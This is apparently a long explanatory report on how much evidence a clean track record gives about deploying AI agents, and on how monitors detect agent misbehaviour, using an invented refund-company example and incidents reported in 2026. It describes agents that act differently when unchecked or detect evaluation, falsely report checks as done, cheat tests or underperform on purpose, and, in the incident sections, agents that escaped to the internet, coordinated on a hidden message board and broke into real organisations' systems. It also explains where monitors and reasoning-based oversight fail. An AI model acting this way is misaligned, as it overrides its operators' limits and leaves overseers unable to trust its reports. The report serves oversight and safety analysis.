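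Promotion rules can require far less evidence than this. Sato's draft sets the minimum at 20 sessions, which may be enough to estimate how often an agent finishes its work but provides almost no evidence about rare harm. An agent that caused harm in one session out of ten would have a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without causing any.

### A score of 99.5%

The beta reputation score makes the same record look much more impressive. For s successes and f failures, the score is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). An agent with no record scores 1/2, as if it had already succeeded once and failed once. After 200 successes and no failures, it scores 201/202, or 99.5%.

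That number is the estimated probability that the next run will succeed, assuming every failure rate was equally likely before the first run. One failure in 202 runs would still mean about 50 harmful refunds a day. Under the same assumption, the chance that the next 10,000 runs will all be clean is 201/10,201, or about 2%.

The score and the 3/n bound are compatible, but the score makes it hard to see how much evidence there is. An agent needs only 23 successes in a row to reach 96%. After 200 it has 99.5%, and after 30,000 it has 99.997%. The last two scores are half a point apart, although the longer record rules out failure rates 150 times lower. A manager deciding whether to authorise a promotion would learn more from the number of checked runs than from the score.

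The 3/n bound can also mislead if people treat it as a forecast. A company that planned for a failure rate of 1.5% after 200 clean runs would hire clerks to deal with 150 harmful refunds a day, when there might be only one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that such caution can backfire when people use the bound in later decisions. It also warns that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting advice. For example, another common starting assumption would halve the failure rate that the beta score implies after 200 successes.

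The paper advises using all the available information. If the same agent has handled a million refunds for other shops, the company shouldn't ignore them. But they would far outweigh the company's own 200, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how closely the other shops resemble the company.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how anyone could show that software met the standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical airliner systems. This standard is less extreme than it sounds, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

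For an observer with no earlier reason to trust or distrust the software, they derived a simple formula. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so software that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure. For the refund agent, 30,000 clean checks, which take 150 days, would give an even chance that the next 30,000 runs, about three days' work, are clean.

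Someone who already had strong grounds for trusting the software could be more confident, but mostly because of those grounds. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe it is that reliable before the test starts. Better statistics wouldn't help, because there is too little evidence.

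*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two researchers, reaffirms their basic message but objects to treating it as a fixed limit on how reliable anyone could show software to be. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. An agent with 10,000 short runs a day can provide evidence faster than an aircraft can, as long as somebody checks enough of the runs.

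In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars cause no more of them than human drivers do.

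Ten years later, part of that obstacle has gone. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and more than 4 million a week since, over nine times the pace that Kalra and Paddock assumed. Its published comparison implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can examine the crash reports it uses. Waymo accumulated these miles by carrying passengers, so they don't contradict the argument that a developer can't drive enough miles *before* release.

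A record with no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of recording none. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer in Atlanta comes mainly from airbag deployments and less serious injuries, which happen often enough for a useful comparison.

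### The argument for promotion

Collecting more runs deals only with the shortage of evidence. To get from a clean record to a promotion, the company also needs five premises:

1. Staff judged the past runs correctly.
2. The future tasks resemble the past ones, both in kind and in what a mistake would cost.
3. The agent is still the one that built the record.
4. Runs fail independently of one another.
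5. The agent acts the same way when nobody is checking and when it has more power.

If all five hold, a long clean record is good evidence. Each of them can fail without leaving any mark on the record.

**Correct judgement.** A clerk who fails to recognise a harmful run records it as a success. If clerks recognise only half of the harmful runs they check, the company needs 60,000 clean checks instead of 30,000 to rule out the same failure rate. If they can't recognise a certain kind of harm at all, no number of checks will rule it out. Littlewood and Strigini point out that faster machines have made very long software tests feasible, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the program that marks the results is right.

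The company can plant known bad runs to measure how much its clerks miss, then adjust the count accordingly. It can also wait to call a refund clean until the customer and the bank have had time to complain. Both remedies work only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of or will eventually notice.

A clean record is weaker evidence about future behaviour when the tasks or stakes change. Suppose an agent has made 30,000 clean refunds of up to 50 dollars, and the company wants to raise its limit to 5,000. A mistake could now cost 100 times as much. To keep the same ceiling on the expected loss per refund, the company would need to show that the failure rate is 100 times lower, which would take three million clean checks, or 41 years at 200 a day. The higher limit may also attract people who wouldn't have bothered to cheat the company out of 50 dollars, so the agent would face requests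 unlike those in its record.

This objection applies to Sato's draft, which combines an agent's sessions across every kind of work the agent is authorised to do. The draft recommends giving sensitive or irreversible tasks to the agent with the highest judgment score, but an agent could earn that score on routine cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, instead treats reversibility and the severity of a failure as properties of the task.

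The best reply to the objection is to promote the agent in small steps and give it time to build a record at each one. Waymo's city-by-city results are evidence of this kind, since they show whether good performance carried over to new streets. But small steps are less reliable for software than for bridges. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load and infer that lighter loads are safe, whereas Littlewood and Strigini stress that software can fail on particular combinations of events instead of under growing strain, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software problems are. For example, if refunds above 200 dollars go by bank transfer instead of to a card, raising the agent's refund limit from 190 to 210 dollars gives it a tool it has no record of using.

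A clean record covers only one version of the agent, as do the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the company can check about 18,000 runs in that time, so its upper bound on the failure rate never gets below about one in 6,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can reduce reliability, by any amount, and that the only way to be sure of a fix seems to be a long period of use in which it causes no failure. They cite evidence that in some large systems, after many repairs, the next one was as likely to make things worse as better.

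Discarding the whole record at every update would still be wasteful. The company can run last month's requests through the new version, without letting it pay anyone, and examine every case where it decides differently from the old one. It can also consider how earlier updates went, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Littlewood and Strigini use (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as the beta score, for the chance that a development method will succeed again after n successes in a row. Eight harmless updates would give a 90% chance that the ninth is harmless too, which is poor reassurance if the agent controls large payments.

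Fifty copies of one model, unlike fifty clerks, are likely to make the same mistakes. If a swindler finds a letter that fools one copy, he can send it to all of them. Their combined clean record is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from fifty clerks, and after months without a bad refund they could issue 3,000 in one afternoon.

The company should therefore count days as well as runs. If every checked run was clean on each of 150 days, the 3/n rule excludes only a rate of bad days above one in 50, so there could still be about seven a year. Switching some of the work to a second model would help less than the company might hope. When separate teams wrote different versions of a program, reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because some inputs are hard for every version.

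Sharing one model also has advantages. When staff find a fault in one copy, they know where to look in all the others, and one correction can reach every copy. The company can also cap the total that all the copies pay in an hour, which limits the damage from a shared failure however rare such failures are.

### Two agents with the same record

The hardest premise to support with a record is that the agent acts the same when nobody is checking. Imagine that agents A and B have each completed 30,000 checked refunds without a mistake. A handles every request properly, but B pays some bad claims when no clerk is checking. Their records are identical, so any score calculated from them would be too, and the company would promote both.

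A longer record wouldn't separate them. Suppose that before the first run the company thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is like A and a 1% chance that it is like B. It gives the remaining 9% to a third possibility, an agent that makes harmful payments in one run out of a hundred whether or not anyone is checking. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities after a clean record:

| Kind of agent | At the start | After 200 clean checks | After 30,000 clean checks |
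|---|---|---|---|
| Always behaves well (A) | 90% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Harmful in 1% of runs, checked or not | 9% | 1.3% | Practically 0% |
| Harmful only when unchecked (B) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The checks nearly rule out the ordinary bad agent. They leave the odds between A and B unchanged at 90 to 1, because both were certain to produce a clean record. The probability of B rises slightly as the ordinary bad agent becomes less likely. The starting figures are invented, but the checks wouldn't change the odds between A and B whatever figures the company chose.

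B doesn't need a plan. Its training may have rewarded careful work in situations that looked like tests, or clerks may check only during office hours, while the difficult claims arrive at night. In either case, the company's evidence would come from the conditions under which B does well.

An agent could also, in principle, deliberately behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which leading language models detected that they were being evaluated and, in some experiments, adjusted their behaviour in response. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that good behaviour in a recognisable test will continue in ordinary work.

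The company can distinguish A from B if B cannot tell which runs clerks will check. It could let the agent finish its work, then draw 200 runs at random from the day's log, so that nothing in a run would reveal whether it would be sampled. If B paid a bad claim in one run out of a hundred, a day's sample would contain at least one of those runs about 87% of the time. Checking finished work has this advantage over staging tests, which an agent may be able to recognise.

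Reviewing randomly selected runs can't show what an agent would do with more power. An agent that behaves well with a $50 limit and badly with a $5,000 limit has no bad runs to find until after its promotion. The cause could be as simple as the agent misunderstanding a rule about large payments. Evidence about such an agent has to come from tests, which have their own weakness, or from its early days at the new limit.

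### Less evidence as the stakes rise

Companies promote agents partly to save the work of checking them, so each promotion tends to reduce the evidence available for deciding on the next. Suppose the refund company has three tiers. Clerks check every run in the lowest tier, 2% in the middle and 0.2% in the highest, while the payment limit rises from $50 to $500 to $5,000. The agent spends 30 days in each tier and passes every check.

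| Payment limit | Runs checked a day | Failure rates ruled out after 30 days | Largest daily loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 5 dollars |
| 500 dollars | 200 | Above 1 in 2,000 | 2,500 dollars |
| 5,000 dollars | 20 | Above 1 in 200 | 250,000 dollars |

The last column is an upper bound because it assumes that each harmful run pays out the full limit. Each row uses only the evidence from its own tier. The company could count the 300,000 clean runs from the lowest tier towards the higher tiers if it were sure that large refunds resemble small ones and that the agent treats them alike. But both assumptions are in doubt, and the tier where they matter most provides the fewest chances to check them.

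A manager reading three monthly reports would see zero harmful runs in each. Unless the reports also gave the number of checks, the third month would look as reassuring as the first.

### Random checks and fixed caps

One remedy is to continue random checks in every tier, without reducing their number when the agent is promoted. At 200 random checks a day, a clean month in the highest tier would lower the ceiling in the table from $250,000 to $25,000 a day.

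The company can do better with the same amount of work by checking a larger share of the large refunds. Suppose only 100 of the day's refunds are above 500 dollars. Clerks could check all 100 and a random 100 of the rest. After 30 clean days, each group would have 3,000 checks, which rules out failure rates above about one in 1,000. At that rate, the company could lose at most about 500 dollars a day on large refunds and 5,000 on small ones, for a total near 5,500. The agent might learn that clerks check every large refund, but it still couldn't get one wrong without a clerk checking it.

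These checks use some of the labour that promotion was supposed to save. Two hundred checks a day take about four clerks, while checking everything at the same pace would take more than 200. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on the size of the loss they might prevent, and they probably aren't for an agent that never pays more than 50 dollars.

A second remedy is to cap trust at a level that no record can raise. Littlewood and Strigini describe a precedent in British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater safety, engineers had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms, however good the software's record was.

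For the refund agent, the payment provider could enforce the cap. The agent's 10,000 daily refunds normally total about 600,000 dollars, so the provider could stop all payments once the day's total reached 900,000. Even if every copy of the agent failed at once, the company couldn't lose more than that in a day. The limit holds without any of the five premises, although it depends on the provider's software working and on the agent having no other way to pay.

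One drawback of a cap is that a large product recall could push legitimate refunds past 900,000 dollars and leave customers waiting until a person raised the limit. Another is that a safe agent would remain capped forever, since it could never prove that it didn't need a cap. The company can reduce these drawbacks by basing the cap on the loss it could survive and raising it only when that amount changes. The cap then doesn't depend on the agent's record or on any argument about how similar next year's refunds will be to last year's.

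## Which misbehaviour shows up in the record

A cap on payments limits the loss from a failure that nobody notices. How often the company needs that protection depends on which failures show up in its records. Some harmful acts are visible in a single log entry, but a reviewer would miss others even after reading every entry.

### Four conditions for detection

A company detects harm in time only if four conditions hold:

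1. The act falls within a layer that somebody records, such as the harness log or the payment provider's ledger.
2. The record distinguishes the act from harmless ones.
3. A monitor or a person examines that part of the record and flags the act.
4. The alert comes early enough to prevent the harm or limit it.

Detection fails if any one condition fails, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the company would detect about 66% of harmful acts in time (0.9⁴).

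Google DeepMind (2026) measures its monitoring by coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and time-to-response. None of these directly measures whether the record distinguishes harmful acts from harmless ones. Recall depends on that distinction, but a company can calculate recall only for misbehaviour it knows about, and it is least likely to know about harmful acts that look harmless in every record.

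A record can show that an act happened without showing whether it was allowed. In Zhao's invented law firm, the log entry for one email doesn't refer to any approval, and the firm lost the permission server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate finding. That seems right, because a firm that reported only proven violations would look better for having lost the evidence.

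### Five cases

The refund agent could cause harm in ways that leave very different evidence.

| Case | Evidence needed | Most suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the table of customer records | The request to delete it | A fixed rule that checks each request before the harness executes it |
| The agent overpays by two dollars on every request | Totals over many runs and an independent figure to compare them with | A statistical check on averages and totals |
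| The agent reports a check that it never made | A record from the system that would have carried out the check | A program that compares claims with that record |
| Three agents each take a permitted step, and together they leak customer data | Linked records from all three agents | A monitor that follows the data from one agent to the next |
| The agent notices a fraud and doesn't report it | Evidence that it noticed | A required answer in every run, tested with planted frauds, or a model that reads the agent's reasoning |

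Suppose the company has given the agent a database tool for correcting addresses, and the agent uses it to delete the whole table. No refund requires deleting a table, so a rule can recognise the command without information about the agent's reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concludes that, for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor that sees only actions. But the database may finish the deletion within a second, and an alert after that can only prompt staff to restore a backup.

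Suppose each refund includes return postage, which the agent estimates from the parcel's weight. Honest estimates vary by a few dollars, so a reviewer has no reason to question an estimate of eight dollars when six would be accurate. If the agent overpays by two dollars on each of 10,000 requests a day, it costs the company 20,000 dollars, which is too little to trigger the provider's daily cap.

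An excess of two dollars per refund is much easier to see in an average than in a single payment. If refunds average 60 dollars with a standard deviation of 20, two dollars is a tenth of a standard deviation for a single payment. The average of n independent payments has a standard deviation of 20/√n, which is 20 cents for a day's 10,000 payments, so the same excess raises the daily average by ten standard deviations. After 1,600 payments, or about four hours, the average would already be about four standard deviations too high, and the company would have lost 3,200 dollars.

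The average also moves when customers return more sofas, so such a sensitive monitor would raise false alarms. And if the agent has overpaid since its first day, the excess is part of the baseline. The company can avoid both problems by comparing the postage it refunded with what the carrier charged for the same parcels.

Ordinary software monitoring wouldn't help, because every payment succeeds. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs Coralogix, a company that sells monitoring tools, points out that an agent can return normal status codes and still do harm. He recommends comparing an agent's actions with later events such as incidents and human corrections. That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't catch a two-dollar error that nobody has noticed, because there would be no correction to compare it with.

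An agent handling a customer's returned kettle might write that it has confirmed the serial number with the manufacturer when it hasn't. Only the harness log or the manufacturer's record of enquiries can show that the check was never made.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a similar case. An agent failed to revoke a login credential and couldn't verify the result, but marked the work as completed. Two other fields in its report recorded the failure, so a reader who read them would have found the contradiction. The benchmark had induced the agent to give the false status, so the case doesn't show how often agents do this unprompted.

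*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a deployed system in which several agents reported fixing faults in code. Four of ten such claims failed a mechanical check. Most often, the agent had given the wrong location for the fix, so some of the fixes may have existed elsewhere. Ten claims are too few to estimate a failure rate.

Comparing a claim with a tool's output doesn't show whether the tool was right. *AgentAudit* therefore compares the agent's answer with the tool's output, and the tool's output with a correct answer hidden from the agent. If the tool returns a fare of 5,000 dollars and the agent reports 1,000, the agent made the error. Hidden correct answers exist only in simulations, so the refund company would have to ask the manufacturer.

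The refund agent saves a list of customers with broken lamps, including their addresses, to a shared folder for the quality team. A reporting agent copies the folder's contents into a monthly report, and a third agent emails the report to suppliers. The company permits each step, and each agent's log looks the same as it did last month. The leak is visible only to someone who knows that the addresses in the first log are also in the attachment in the third.

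A shared run identifier wouldn't connect these records, because the runs may be days apart and no agent gave another a task. A monitor could instead label the addresses as personal data when the refund agent reads them and attach the label to every copy. A rule could then stop the third agent from sending a labelled file outside the company. This works only while the label stays attached, and an agent that rewrites the list as a paragraph may drop it.

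Bühler and colleagues describe an actual case, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, that was easier to detect. Agents were building a spreadsheet together, but a fault prevented them from reading each other's files. They passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service, although their instructions limited them to local files. A single upload was enough to break that instruction, so one agent's record would have been enough to detect the violation.

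**The unreported fraud.** The agent notices that three customers have sent the same photo of a broken lamp. It pays all three and tells nobody. The log contains three ordinary refunds and nothing for a monitor to flag. A monitor could require a fraud report for every duplicate photo, but this only works if an image-matching tool found the duplicate, because the tool's result is then in the log. If the model noticed the match by itself, its tool calls are identical to those of an agent that noticed nothing.

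The company can make the omission visible by requiring the agent to record in every run whether it saw signs of fraud. A simple program can then find missing answers, and clerks can test for false "no" answers by planting duplicate photos. The test can't show whether the agent missed a duplicate or chose not to report it, but the company needs to fix the problem either way.

Omissions can also go unnoticed when the result is correct. Bühler and colleagues looked at tasks where an agent had passed every test in three runs, and found that in 17% of cases it hadn't used the developers' guidance for the task. In one example, the guidance told an agent to find fabricated references in a bibliography by looking up each entry in scholarly databases. None of these lookups succeeded. The agent instead identified the three fabricated entries from odd-looking identifiers and the lack of an exact match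 in one database, and it passed all nine tests. The same shortcut could easily fail on a bibliography with more convincing fabrications.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

The agent's chain of thought may be the only place where the unreported fraud appears. Before paying, the model might write that the three photos match but that reporting them would delay the refunds. Reasoning can add to the record of an agent's actions by revealing its aims, its reasons for a choice and plans it hasn't yet carried out. A stated plan gives a monitor more time to respond. If the agent writes that it will change the card number and then pay, the monitor can raise an alert before the agent makes either request.

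An agent's reasoning also helps to distinguish mistakes from deliberate acts. OpenAI gives the example of a model that performs badly in a test. From the model's actions alone, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or is underperforming on purpose. The refund company would want to correct the two-dollar overpayment in either case, but a deliberate overpayment would cast doubt on everything else the agent had done.

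The text isn't a transcript of the model's internal processing, however. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- Writing the text helps the model reach the answer, but the words don't describe how it did so.
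- The text carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

Researchers can test for the first problem by adding a hint that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The other two need different tests.

The reasoning may also be incomplete or unavailable. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return it in encrypted form, so the customer has a record of the agent's actions but not its reasons. Davies and Bearman add that models' reasoning sometimes departs from standard English. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts of the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow the originals.

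An admission in the reasoning is therefore much more informative than its absence. Suppose 60% of harmful runs contain an admission and harmless runs almost never do. An admission would almost prove the run harmful, but a run without one would still have about 40% of its original odds of being harmful. A company shouldn't clear a suspicious payment just because the agent gave a respectable reason for it.

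### How much reasoning improves detection

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured the benefit on coding tasks, using 1,095 runs in which agents cheated by passing an automatic check without doing the intended work and 984 honest runs. A monitor gave each run a suspicion score. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 5% of honest runs, but the main monitor flagged 8.4% of them in their tests.

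Shiromani and Richter estimate that actions alone revealed about 77% of the cheating. In the other 23% (251 runs), a monitor that could read the reasoning caught the cheating, and another that saw only the actions missed it. The two monitors used different models, which may explain some of the gap. With other action-only monitors and thresholds, the share that depended on reasoning ranged from about 10% to 44%. Shiromani and Richter had also removed runs in which a command named the exploit, because any monitor would catch those. Actions would probably reveal a larger share of the cheating if those runs were included.

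Reasoning was most useful for detecting omissions. Detection depended on the reasoning in 34% of runs where the agent left out required work, compared with 9% of runs where it tampered with something. This fits the refund cases, since a deleted table is obvious without explanation but an unreported fraud is not.

The benefit looks smaller when researchers average over all kinds of cheating. One common measure is the chance that a monitor scores a random cheating run higher than a random honest one. In an earlier analysis of the same dataset, removing the reasoning lowered that chance from 97% to 92%. Shiromani and Richter also cite a study in which withholding the reasoning sometimes made a monitor more accurate. They argue that such averages obscure the cases for which people want to read the reasoning. Those are also the cases where the monitor depends most on the agent's honesty about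 its intentions, so its good results there are the least secure.

In OpenAI's tests, too, monitors that saw a model's reasoning, with or without its actions, did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning generally helped. In each test, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score combines the true-positive rate with the share of harmless cases that the monitor clears, so it does not depend on how rare harm is.

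### GPT-6 Astra's less informative reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it warned that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and the system card calls the decrease "substantial".

Astra is harder to monitor mainly because it writes less reasoning. What it writes often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning, most of the difference disappeared, but Astra remained harder to monitor in tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions. In the health questions, an outside influence had changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented them as if it had reached them independently.

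Astra also seems to need written reasoning less often. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. If a model can do harm without planning it in writing, a monitor may have only its actions to examine.

Astra's actions were more revealing than Sol's. OpenAI attributes this partly to quirks of the tests and partly to a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. The improvement didn't make up for the loss of reasoning, so monitors that saw everything generally still did worse with Astra. Other models may change in a different way. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small models that process their input several times before producing each word. In several examples,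 one model's final answers became shorter with more passes and stopped mentioning the hint behind them, though its reasoning still mentioned it. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

OpenAI points out that its concerns about Astra rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. But the loss of informative reasoning also appeared in tests without that instruction. OpenAI released the model because its other tests suggest Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the reasoning, some of the drop could reflect weaker detection rather than better behaviour. OpenAI warns that if the trend continues, it would probably soon have much less confidence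 in its current monitors' ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

Other developers have reported similar concerns. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still readable, and Anthropic has raised the issue for its most powerful models. The developers use different tests, so the published figures don't show whose models are easiest to monitor. A refund company choosing between reading the agent's reasoning for signs of fraud and requiring a recorded answer should therefore start with the recorded answer, because it can still test that after the model next changes.

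### Harm that has to be repeated

Most of the misbehaviour observed in agents has been overt, partly because overt misbehaviour is easier to find. Staged tests reduce this bias because researchers check every run for cheating. Shiromani and Richter told agents built on three models to cheat on 27 tasks, and obtained 127 cheating runs. The agents' actions alone revealed 111 of them. A monitor that also read the agents' reasoning caught all 127, though 13 only narrowly, using a threshold set separately for each model from its honest runs.

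A weak monitor can also do well against harm that an agent has to repeat. If the monitor has a chance p of catching each harmful act, and the acts are independent, its chance of catching at least one of k acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of catching each act | 1 act | 10 acts | 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a swindler wants to collect 6,000 dollars through false claims for 60-dollar lamps. He needs 100 refunds, so a monitor that catches only 3% of them has a 95% chance of catching at least one. On average, it would first catch him at about the 33rd refund, after a loss of roughly 2,000 dollars. The clerk who reads the alert then has to look for the other claims, or the swindler can continue. Deleting the customer table takes only one action, so the monitor doesn't get repeated chances to catch it.

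The formula fails when the monitor misses repeated acts for the same reason. If it catches 20% of the false claims in half of all fraud schemes and none in the other half, its average is 10%, so the formula gives an 88% chance of catching a scheme within 20 claims. The correct figure is 49%, and no number of further claims would raise it above 50%. The same error occurs if a fault is already part of the baseline, or if the agent misbehaves only when nobody is checking.

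Whether reviewers catch the two-dollar overpayment depends on the evidence they use. It affects all 10,000 runs a day, so all 200 of the clerks' random checks would include it. If each check had an independent 2% chance of exposing the error, the clerks would have a 98% chance of finding it on the first day. But if they never compare the postage with the carrier's charges, they could check all 10,000 runs and still miss it.

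## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about monitoring

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. More cases became public over the following months, some of which had happened before the first. These incidents show how monitoring works outside a staged experiment, including who noticed the agents' actions, how long that took and what people could learn from the records afterwards.

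### Transcripts that nobody had read

During security tests, several of Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, the earliest of which dates from April. The company generally stores the transcripts of such tests, so the evidence already existed. But nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, noticed it until Anthropic began a search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach.

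Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that search. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its security tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to contact hadn't detected anything.

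The breach went unnoticed for about three months but took only two days to find once somebody looked. Of the four conditions for detection, the first to fail was that someone must examine the record. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

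The search also missed a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the breach. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The agent seems never to have read the transcript of the January run, so making it better at judging transcripts wouldn't have helped.

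Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is only moderately reassuring, because a search that caught half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it began.

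### Replaying a run from its transcript

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The models' reasoning supported that explanation. In its later assessment, the company concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements.

Researchers used the stored transcripts to test the explanation. They restarted a model at a chosen point in a run, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of replays,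 compared with 69%). A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information.

Researchers need the old model and everything it had read up to that point to run such an experiment, so an ordinary log of tool calls isn't enough. A company that rents its model and keeps only the log could establish what its agent did but would have to guess what might have stopped it.

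Anthropic used the same transcripts to test which of its monitors would have noticed the breaches. One monitor, which reads the transcript and chain of thought after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In another case the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed the breach if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. A company that can afford two monitors should therefore run one with the reasoning and one without it.

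Anthropic built newer monitors to block this kind of behaviour as it happens, and they reliably caught the breaches when tested. That is a useful check, but the monitors were built for the type of failure they were tested on and may do worse on new types.

### An alert two weeks before the attack

In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and were active in its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged, and disclosed it on 16 July. It didn't know which model was involved or who was operating it, according to ElcomSoft, a forensic software company. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July,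 a week after the main attack had ended.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents were mostly supposed to work in isolation, but some had begun exchanging messages on an improvised message board during training runs that OpenAI dates to May and June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using such a board. An internal team had seen an agent do this a month earlier. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the attack began two weeks later.

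In June, OpenAI had a record of the behaviour, a monitor that flagged it and enough time to respond, but it misjudged how serious the behaviour was. Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that started in July. A wider response, such as finding out how the agents were communicating and whether others could do the same, would have given OpenAI a better chance of preventing it.

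### What METR could and couldn't reconstruct

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of the incident. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

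The investigators could estimate how much was missing from the agents' transcripts because they also had the message board. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. They could not have made this estimate from the transcripts alone.

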